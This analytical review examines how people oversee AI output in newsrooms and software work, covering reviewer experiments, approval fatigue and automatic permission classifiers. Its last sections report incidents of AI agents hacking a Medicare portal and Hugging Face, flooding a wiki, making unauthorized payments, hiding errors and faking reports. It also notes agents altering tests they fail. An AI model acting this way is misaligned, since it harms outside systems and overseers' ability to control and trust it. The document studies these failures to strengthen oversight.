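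Reisjå and Løvlie describe a "Catch-22" in which newsrooms depend on experienced journalists to catch AI errors, but using AI may stop journalists from gaining that experience. The worry is reasonable, but ten months of interviews with nine people can't show whether anyone's skills declined, so for now it is a prediction.

Liv Maren Mæhre Vold (2026), editor of Fjell-Ljom, writes with a colleague in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* that the newspaper has tried AI on hundreds of stories since January. When they asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, it repeatedly added quotations, although the minutes contained none. The content of these quotations wasn't exactly wrong, so someone who had attended the meeting might have accepted them. Adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem. Searching the minutes for each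 quotation would need no AI, and the editors say they prefer fixed rules wherever they are enough. They keep human decisions for tasks that need journalistic judgement or where an error would have serious consequences.

### Too much to check

For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ramaa Sharma spoke to 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Almost every newsroom still treated human oversight as its main safeguard against AI errors, and several people said it was under strain. Sannuta Raghu, head of AI at the Indian news site Scroll, said that staff now scrutinise text they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing, and that this tires them. Scroll has limited how much AI-assisted work it expects them to review.

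Limiting how many articles each reviewer reads could improve safety as well as morale, since a tired reviewer may catch more errors in total by reading fewer articles. The limit reduces errors if Scroll publishes fewer AI-assisted articles as a result. If Scroll instead publishes the remaining articles unread, the benefit depends on how steeply reviewers' attention falls as they read more.

The European Union's AI Act gives publishers a reason to say that someone has reviewed a text. Since August 2026, it has required organisations to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who oversees responsible AI at Czech Television, doubts that the exception will work well, and points out that reviewers can easily skip opening the citations. Readers cannot tell whether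 a reviewer has opened them.

Even a careful reviewer can miss some problems by checking articles one at a time. James Fletcher, the BBC's responsible AI lead, gives the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often, which nobody could tell from one text but would be obvious from 10,000. Someone with an hour a day could therefore spend part of it using a program to count patterns across the whole output, which takes about as long for 10,000 articles as for 1,000.

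For *Beyond the Summary* (2026), researchers observed journalists in a local television newsroom in the American Midwest as they accepted, revised or rejected text from an AI editorial tool. Staff caught passages that were fluent and plausible but wrong about the local area, and corrected them before broadcast. Management had presented the tool as a way to save effort, but staff had more checking to do.

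These findings come from a first round of observation in one newsroom, and the study gives no counts. Even a longer study of this kind would have trouble detecting missed errors, because an observer can record the corrections a journalist makes but won't notice when the journalist accepts a false sentence unless the observer recognises that it is false.

### When developers look at an agent's work

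Software developers have supervised coding agents long enough to form habits. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The researchers work at Microsoft and drew 12 of the developers from there because people at other companies were reluctant to discuss their work.

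Developers put in much of their effort before the agent wrote anything. They kept files of standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and divided large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. They also drafted plans with the agent and corrected them, partly to reduce later checking and repair. One developer sometimes wrote the central part of the code himself when the agent kept misunderstanding the task during planning.

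The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. In production software they usually gave it small tasks that took about a minute or less, which left little to watch. If a run took unusually long, some suspected that the agent had gone wrong. Some found it easier to stop the agent and start again with better instructions than to correct it partway through.

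Developers talked most about reviewing the finished code. How closely they read it depended on what it was for. One approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Some developers felt they had to review everything again after each correction, since an agent asked to fix one thing might change others.

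Few of them could read everything, so they used shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Why it saves time | How an error can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the plan as a record of what the agent did | A plan is much shorter than the code | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The computer does the checking | The tests don't cover the error |
| Skimming the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes | A glance takes seconds | The error looks plausible |
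| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory | The developer needn't learn the subject first | The developer has nothing to compare the answer with |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much code the agents produce. But the shortcuts aren't equally safe. Tests are the best of the four because they run the actual code, whereas a plan is written before the code exists. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. That would resemble input-only curation, but with an automatic gate at the end to stop any program that fails the tests.

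Tests are a much weaker gate if the agent writes them as well as the code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that developers rarely write tests before asking AI for code, and that tests generated along with the code are not independent evidence. Suppose an agent writes a program to calculate when a tenancy ends and misreads the notice period as two weeks. It may well write a test that checks for two weeks, and the program will pass. An agent may also change a test that its code fails, a risk that *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) mentions.

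### A survey a year later

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers in August and September 2026. They kept 203 responses and discarded 380, most of them because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast. About 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites another study in which a participant said that a week's new code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading all of that would take an entire 40-hour week at four to eight lines a minute.

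Fifty-nine percent of respondents found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, the highest share for any of the ten supervision tasks. Yet 83% said that agents reduced their workload. Both can be true, because a job can involve less work overall while the remaining work becomes harder.

In the survey, 57% of respondents said they watched agents' output and stepped in when necessary, which is more than the interviews would suggest. Agents' tasks may have become long enough to be worth watching, or respondents may find it easier to tick a box than to describe to an interviewer what they actually do.

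About 52% of respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and 69% said that line-by-line review could not keep up. At least a fifth must have said both, and for many of them careful review presumably means something less than reading every line. Among all those who said they reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved at least one kind of action the agent took while working without looking closely.

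### Editors and developers compared

People in both trades said they check work fastest when it is their own. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he could review his own code much faster than an agent's, and compared it to reading his own handwriting. A reporter at Bergens Tidende writes the story before the AI summarises it, but a developer who delegates a task may have written none of the code. The developer then lacks the knowledge that makes checking quick, and planning with the agent restores only part of it.

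| Who checks | What they had done themselves | Reported effort | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter, Bergens Tidende | Written the full story | Seconds to two minutes | About one summary in ten needs a fix |
| Reporter, Cleveland.com | Usually gathered the facts | Part of a process that frees a day for reporting | None published, according to an editor |
| Quiz maker, NRK | Made earlier quizzes | More than doing the work by hand | Some serious, found while making the quiz |
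| Intern, TV2 | No earlier quiz | Less than by hand | Four or five in the quiz |
| Developers interviewed in 2025 | Often the plan | More than reviewing their own code | No count |

Developers have a large advantage over newspapers because they can run the code to test it. Newspapers have no equivalent test for whether an article is true, although they can automate narrow checks, such as searching a document for a quotation. However, relying on a final review is riskier for developers if their agent has already changed a live system before the review.

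Some of the weaker checking habits are very similar in newsrooms and software development. For a quiz, a journalist at the newspaper Dagbladet asked two AI systems about party policy and double-checked the facts where they disagreed. A developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers matched. Comparing answers takes little effort and directs attention to doubtful cases, but it can't reveal a mistake that both systems make. The Dagbladet journalist also didn't know whether the colleagues who checked his quiz had used AI.

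People in both trades were also less able to check work on subjects they knew little about. TV2's intern followed up on answers that looked wrong to her, but economic policy was not her strong point. A developer used an agent to build a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He read every line and thought the code "looked legit". In the earlier formula, d_ij therefore depends on the person as well as on the stage and the type of error, and it may be lowest when the person most needs the AI's help.

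### Effort, habits and missed errors

Interviews are a good way to learn why people check as they do. A record of the TV2 intern's questions would show which answers she followed up, but not that she chose them because something looked wrong. The developers also explained why they seldom watched their agents, which matters to anyone considering building a better screen for watching them.

People are less reliable when they estimate how long work takes. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although they had taken 19% longer. Vold's estimates for Bergens Tidende could be wrong by a similar amount or more. A 19% error would not eliminate the difference between checking time and writing time, at least for the reporter's part.

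The people who agree to be interviewed are probably not typical either. Trattner's three newsrooms agreed to discuss their methods with a researcher they already worked with, and Dhanorkar and colleagues deliberately chose heavy users at well-resourced companies. Two mentors who have visited about 60 Norwegian newsrooms to advise local papers on AI offer a less selective view. One of them, Håvard Wannebo, admits he has seen serious cases of misuse (Silvola, 2026, *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner*).

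Interviews can't show how many errors checkers miss, because a person who misses an error doesn't know about it. Suppose Bergens Tidende publishes 20 summaries a day and reporters fix two of them, in line with Vold's guess. Vold would give the same honest answer whether those two were the only faulty summaries or the reporters had missed two more that readers then saw.

The TV2 intern could give a number only because someone had found the errors in her quiz. Bergens Tidende could get a better figure by having someone recheck a random sample of approved summaries against the full stories, which would take perhaps a few minutes each. It could also add known errors to some summaries before the reporters see them, as researchers do in controlled experiments, and count how many the reporters correct.

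## Experiments on people reviewing the work of AI systems

In a controlled experiment, researchers know in advance which of the AI system's answers are wrong, so they can count how many errors a reviewer catches. They can also time the review.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three such studies by researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft program in which an agent browses the web for a user. The program displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, screenshots and a final answer. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

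### Checking a finished task

The researchers first watched people use the unmodified program. Participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan or take over the browser at any time. Among the attempts that finished, one of nine orders for a Hawaiian pizza was wrong, as were five of ten lists of tuna appetisers from a recipe site and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

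In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, although the cart held only two.

The researchers then mocked up three shorter displays and asked people to judge finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps. The citation display explained the answer in a few sentences linked to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

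| Display | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

Reviewers caught the largest share of errors with the specification, but they also took the longest with it. At these speeds, a reviewer who spent an hour checking only wrong answers would catch about six with the citation display, four with the specification and three with the flowchart, so a reviewer with limited time might prefer citations. These figures are rough because each display came with different questions and the times include thinking aloud.

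People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This helps explain the flowchart's poor result, because a sensible series of steps can still include one that the agent carried out badly.

For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the full record of the agent's work. Reviewers could click a requirement to go to the relevant screenshot and text. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They judged four with this display and four with the ordinary one. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

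The share of correct verdicts rose only from 73% with the ordinary display to 77% with the new one. Judging by the paper's averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from two correct answers that participants wrongly rejected with the ordinary display. When participants did catch an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271. When they missed one, their average confidence that the answer was right was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

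The study had only 12 participants, so these differences are all imprecise. There may have been no gain in speed, and the data only just rule out no increase in misplaced confidence. Still, the increase is worrying, because a reviewer who feels sure will probably stop checking. The researchers had prepared the new display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check mark. They suspect these marks contributed to the false confidence.

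### Approving a plan, a step or a result

Researchers could test when a person should step in by giving similar groups of people the same agent with the same faults. One group would approve the agent's plan, another each step, and a third only the result. The researchers would then compare how much harm remained and how many minutes each group spent. Very few experiments vary the timing of review, and those that do usually leave out one of the groups or one of the measurements.

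A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone had already given reason to doubt that adding a person always helps. It combined 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. This means a person can make good AI work worse, but human review may still be useful, because the combination could still have done better than the weaker of the two.

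That happened in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the closest thing to a direct comparison of the timing of oversight. In the study, 248 paid online participants supervised an agent on six everyday tasks, such as payments and travel bookings. Some could edit the plan, some could correct each step as the agent took it, some could do both, and some neither. The table shows how often the agent reached the correct result.

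| Task | Neither | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan wrongly puts two transactions in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Good plan, but the agent often picks the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Good plan that the agent usually carries out correctly | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The first two rows show that whether a check helps depends heavily on where the error arises. People who could correct only the steps rescued none of the runs with the faulty plan, and editing only the plan did not help with the wrong itinerary. Even a check in the right place rescued fewer than a quarter of the runs. In the third row, people who edited a good plan often damaged it. These effects largely cancelled out, and the overall averages did not differ significantly. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, so the success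 rates are out of date, but people still can't find an error by reviewing the plan if the agent has yet to make it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about people who approve a high-level plan and never see the details of a later action.

A newer experiment gives more support to early involvement. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. Agents took problematic actions less often when supervision was built around a plan, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Planning seems to have lowered r_i, the number of errors that arise in the earlier formula, more than it raised the detection rate.

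Timing also affects how long the work takes. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), another experiment with 48 participants, people finished 13.5% sooner when they confirmed the agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end, and 81% preferred it. This is a good reason not to leave every check until the end, but a faster process can still miss more errors. Other experiments change what the approver sees, not when they see it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), for example, assigned 80 volunteers to one of four approval screens.

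### Rules in advance or a prompt each time

A person can also decide before the agent has any plan, by writing rules about what it may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

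One group approved or denied every action. Another approved or denied only the ten actions an AI model had flagged. The last group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | AI model screened first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
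| Approval prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked per minute | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The people who wrote rules did worst, largely because they avoided making decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them as prompts. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

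The firm rules, "allow" and "never", blocked 31 of the 46 unrequested actions they covered (67%), while the prompts led to a refusal in only 33% of cases. People who choose "never" are probably stricter anyway, so making everyone choose a firm rule might not block as much.

In the group with the AI screen, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions and three necessary ones, and people then approved 46% of the unrequested ones. Denying everything it flagged would have stopped all seven, but it would also have blocked three actions the user needed. Whether that would be better depends on how much harm an unrequested action does. Most participants allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which the task didn't call for but many travellers would welcome. Yan's figures therefore mix missed errors with reasonable preferences.

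The comparison has statistical weaknesses too. Yan extended recruitment for the rule-writing group alone, so assignment to groups was not fully random. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rule writers still did reliably worse than people who approved everything, but not reliably worse than the group with the AI screen.

### Why reviewers accept wrong work

The plan with two transactions in one step gives a measure of automation bias because it never produced the correct result unless someone edited it. Yet between 80% and 89% of participants who could read the plan but not change it said they trusted it to work. The other flawed plans are weaker evidence because the agent sometimes succeeded anyway. The study by He and colleagues also had no group that thought a person had written the plan, so some of this trust may be what people would give any plausible plan.

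Anchoring is the tendency of a first answer to influence later judgement, so a reviewer who sees the AI system's answer first is more likely to agree with it. Of the 121 people in He and colleagues' experiment who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. But two flawed plans that started with a quality score of 3 out of 5 averaged between 2.7 and 2.9 after editing, so people were making changes without fixing the flaws. Anchoring could explain this, but so could a failure to understand the task. To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment would need to have some participants write their own plan before seeing the agent's.

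People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as the research on factory re-inspection suggested. The nearest evidence for AI agents comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026). They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks, and an agent wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks and obviously wrong in two others, where it failed the supplied tests. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that passed the tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

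Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

When a silent defect came straight after an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. A visible failure seems to make people alert, and a single success seems enough to relax them. However, those 11 results came from only six people. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, though the difference in fix rates remained after adjusting for this. Participants did about equally well before seeing an obvious failure (39%) and after it (40%) if we ignore how recent the failure was.

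This experiment measures the time since the last failure, which is only loosely related to how rare failures are. None of the experiments here varied how often the agent made mistakes, and all of them included far more mistakes than a good system would make. Two-thirds of the programming tasks began with faulty code, and half the answers in the final Magentic-UI study were wrong. An editor at Bergens Tidende, by contrast, guessed that one summary in ten needed a fix, usually a minor one. If rarity makes errors as much harder to catch in text as it seems to in factories, a reviewer at Bergens Tidende would catch a smaller share of them than the participants in these experiments did.

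### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice the person supervising it gets, even though that person still has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that overseeing agents wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that oversight requires, and that current agents make this worse.

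Their evidence comes mostly from related subjects. They cite studies in which people who used AI for a long time lost skills or thought less critically, and one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite shortcuts that experienced developers take, as found in interviews Passi helped conduct. The evidence doesn't include a study that follows people who oversee agents and tests whether they catch fewer errors after a year than at the start.

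The programming experiment supports part of the argument. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, so losing programming skill would probably make someone a worse reviewer. But people who often used agents did no worse than those who rarely did. With 36 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and frequent users may have been more skilled to begin with.

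Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward that kind of output, which is harder to review critically. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

They argue that developers should give overseers' needs the same priority as the agent's abilities. This argument doesn't depend on proving that skills erode, because if people miss nearly half of the wrong answers on their first day, they need help whether or not they get worse later.

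Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long task. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

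The paper also addresses the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem. It partly agrees, but warns that explanations can create misplaced trust and that no interface can fix a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of expertise. The Magentic-UI results support the warning about trust.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that training on users' preferences may favour fluent and agreeable systems over ones that invite scrutiny. This is a good argument for keeping oversight now, but it is less useful for deciding how much oversight a much more reliable system would need.

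### Remedies that researchers have tried

To reduce anchoring, Mitchell and colleagues recommend having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI system's, though they acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. None of the agent experiments compares people who judged first with people who didn't. In Yan's study, every participant first said how they would want an assistant to handle some example actions. Only about three-quarters of the later outcomes for those actions matched what they had said, so people may not keep closely to a view they stated beforehand. Judging first is also slow when the product is long. A reviewer can decide in seconds whether an agent should read private messages, but writing a program before reading the agent's version would use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

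Putting the source beside the claim takes less effort. The final Magentic-UI study linked each requirement to its evidence, and people found errors somewhat faster but did not find more of them. Reviewers often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Some errors are easier to see when the reviewer can inspect the agent's steps. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as a real European location. The final output gave little sign of this, but a diagram of the agent's workflow showed a missing link between two steps.

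Planting known errors could keep reviewers alert, and managers could use missed ones to identify who needs a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. They report no figures on whether planted errors improve detection.

The programming experiment provides weak evidence that they might. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Everyone got this feedback, so the improvement could equally be due to practice. Participants' confidence barely changed, so they seem to have improved at reviewing but not at judging how well they had reviewed.

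More time may help too. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time went into making the repair.

### From paid participants to professionals

Unlike these participants, professional reviewers know their subject, often know the history of the task, and may lose their job over a serious mistake. Yan's participants were protecting an imaginary bank account for a $10 payment, and spent about eight seconds on each action when they had to approve every one. The difference between beginners and advanced programmers also suggests that experts would do better, although the advanced group had only seven people.

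Other features of the experiments probably make reviewers look better than they are at work. Participants knew that researchers were studying how well they checked, and nobody had to keep checking for months. In the final Magentic-UI study, many people used the browser to do the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life. The companies' employees in that study were also familiar with agents, unlike many of the people who now use them.

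The Magentic-UI studies used models no newer than GPT-5. Better models should make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to recognise, so it is unclear whether reviewers would catch a larger or smaller share of them.

In a field study, Data & Society (2026) observed how professionals in a computational biology laboratory oversaw AI agents. They set the task and permissions beforehand, watched the agent, and reconstructed afterwards what it had done. The researchers concluded that all three forms of oversight were necessary and that each had limits. Like the newsroom observations, this kind of fieldwork doesn't give a detection rate.

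An organisation could estimate its reviewers' detection rate with little extra reviewing time by planting errors in their ordinary work. Suppose it added 50 items containing planted errors and, before release, removed any errors the reviewers missed. If they caught 30, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. At three minutes an item, reviewing all 50 would take two and a half hours. Spreading the items over several months would keep the planted errors rare enough to resemble real ones.

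## Usage records and incident reports from AI agents

The software that runs an AI agent can record every approval prompt and the user's answer, so developers can see how people oversee agents in ordinary work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two sets of such records in 2026. They come mostly from Claude Code, its agent for writing software.

### What users do as they gain experience

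Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code who signed up after September 19, 2025. At the time, the program asked for approval before each action by default. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts to when it stops.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
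| Turns the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic plausibly concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. But many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users stopped the agent because they had enough help. The rate of automatic approval passed 40% at users' 750th session, but people who distrust the tool may give up long before then, which would raise the rate among those who remain.

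Watching also gets harder as turns get longer, and few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that customers had built on its models. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude could not see what happened outside each call, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high.

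The share of actions that nobody can undo depends on the agent's task. Nearly half the calls behind the 0.8% figure were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file repeatedly before anything leaves the computer. The housing association's agent opens two files, writes a draft and sends it, so a reviewer would have to check one action in four, rather than eight in every thousand, to cover all the irreversible ones.

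### Approval fatigue

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

One explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who answer dozens of similar prompts a day stop reading them. The 97% approval rate alone is not enough to establish this, because a careful reviewer would approve just as many prompts if 97% of the actions were fine. Similarly, a user who rejects a plan may have wanted something different rather than found an error.

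Anthropic tested the explanation by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but did not know which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a program that uses an AI classifier to check each action.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
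|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result, because they blocked only about 17% even early in a session. That rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A tester's approval also added very little to the automatic check. Testers blocked six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, well below their overall rate. Some commands were probably hard for both testers and auto mode to recognise, as with the shared blind spots in the earlier calculation.

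The testers worked in an artificial environment, and people protecting their own files might read more carefully. Anthropic published the study in an announcement promoting auto mode and didn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same test, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, a modest difference in motivation can't explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

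### Replacing the prompts

On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode lets routine actions through and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval each time. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automatic mode, called Auto-review.

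Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" at least once for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without an automatic check, those sessions would realistically have had none.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

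The automatic check can fail too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and auto mode missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved auto mode, it missed 7%. These attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own experiment suggests that they would review them poorly if the request for review looked like any other prompt. The advice makes more sense if such requests are rare and look different, but the experiment didn't test that.

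### OpenAI's disclosures

Approval prompts offer no protection when nobody is there to answer them, as in several incidents while OpenAI was training or testing its models. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. The models accessed Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber-security agency. The intrusion lasted for days, and OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI, according to people familiar with the investigation quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

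In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German website for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior. Nolan (2026) reports that some employees had known about it for weeks and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

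OpenAI released its first six reports under the new rules that month (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The incidents included models hiding errors and misusing credentials (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). By October 16 the company had published 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

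### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Canberra time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia.

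Emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November show what happened next. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
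| September 11 | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what it called billions of training and evaluation runs. It sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to a public address for security tips, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. The email said the agent had found a way to make the server run commands without a password. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything.

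The breach became public later in September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised it in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. It also reports that three other government systems may have been compromised. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

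If OpenAI's account is right, the data theft did little direct harm. The delay may have been more dangerous, because anyone else who found the weakness could have used it too. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency in Canberra that could repair the portal. The agency was slow in places, but its handling took only five of the 88 days between the breach and the confirmation, so faster detection and disclosure by OpenAI could have saved much more time than a faster response by the agency.

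### Where a person could have stopped the harm

The published accounts of seven incidents are detailed enough to suggest where someone could have intervened. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it.

| Incident | Before the run | During the run | Afterwards |
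|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Cut off the live internet | Stop when the first site refused access | Repair the portal |
| Hospital-bed data | Cut off the live internet | Stop when the site blocked the request | Delete the copy |
| Cryptocurrency payment | Allow no payments | Ask before paying | Repay the owner |
| Changes to live systems during a search for public data | Allow reading only | Ask before any change | Restore the systems |
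| Hugging Face | Isolate the test | Stop at the first outside connection | Remove the agents' access |
| Wiki | Allow no posting | Notice the number of posts | Delete the posts |
| An AI grader's attempt to upload fraudulent reports | Allow no uploads | Check each report | Discard its results |

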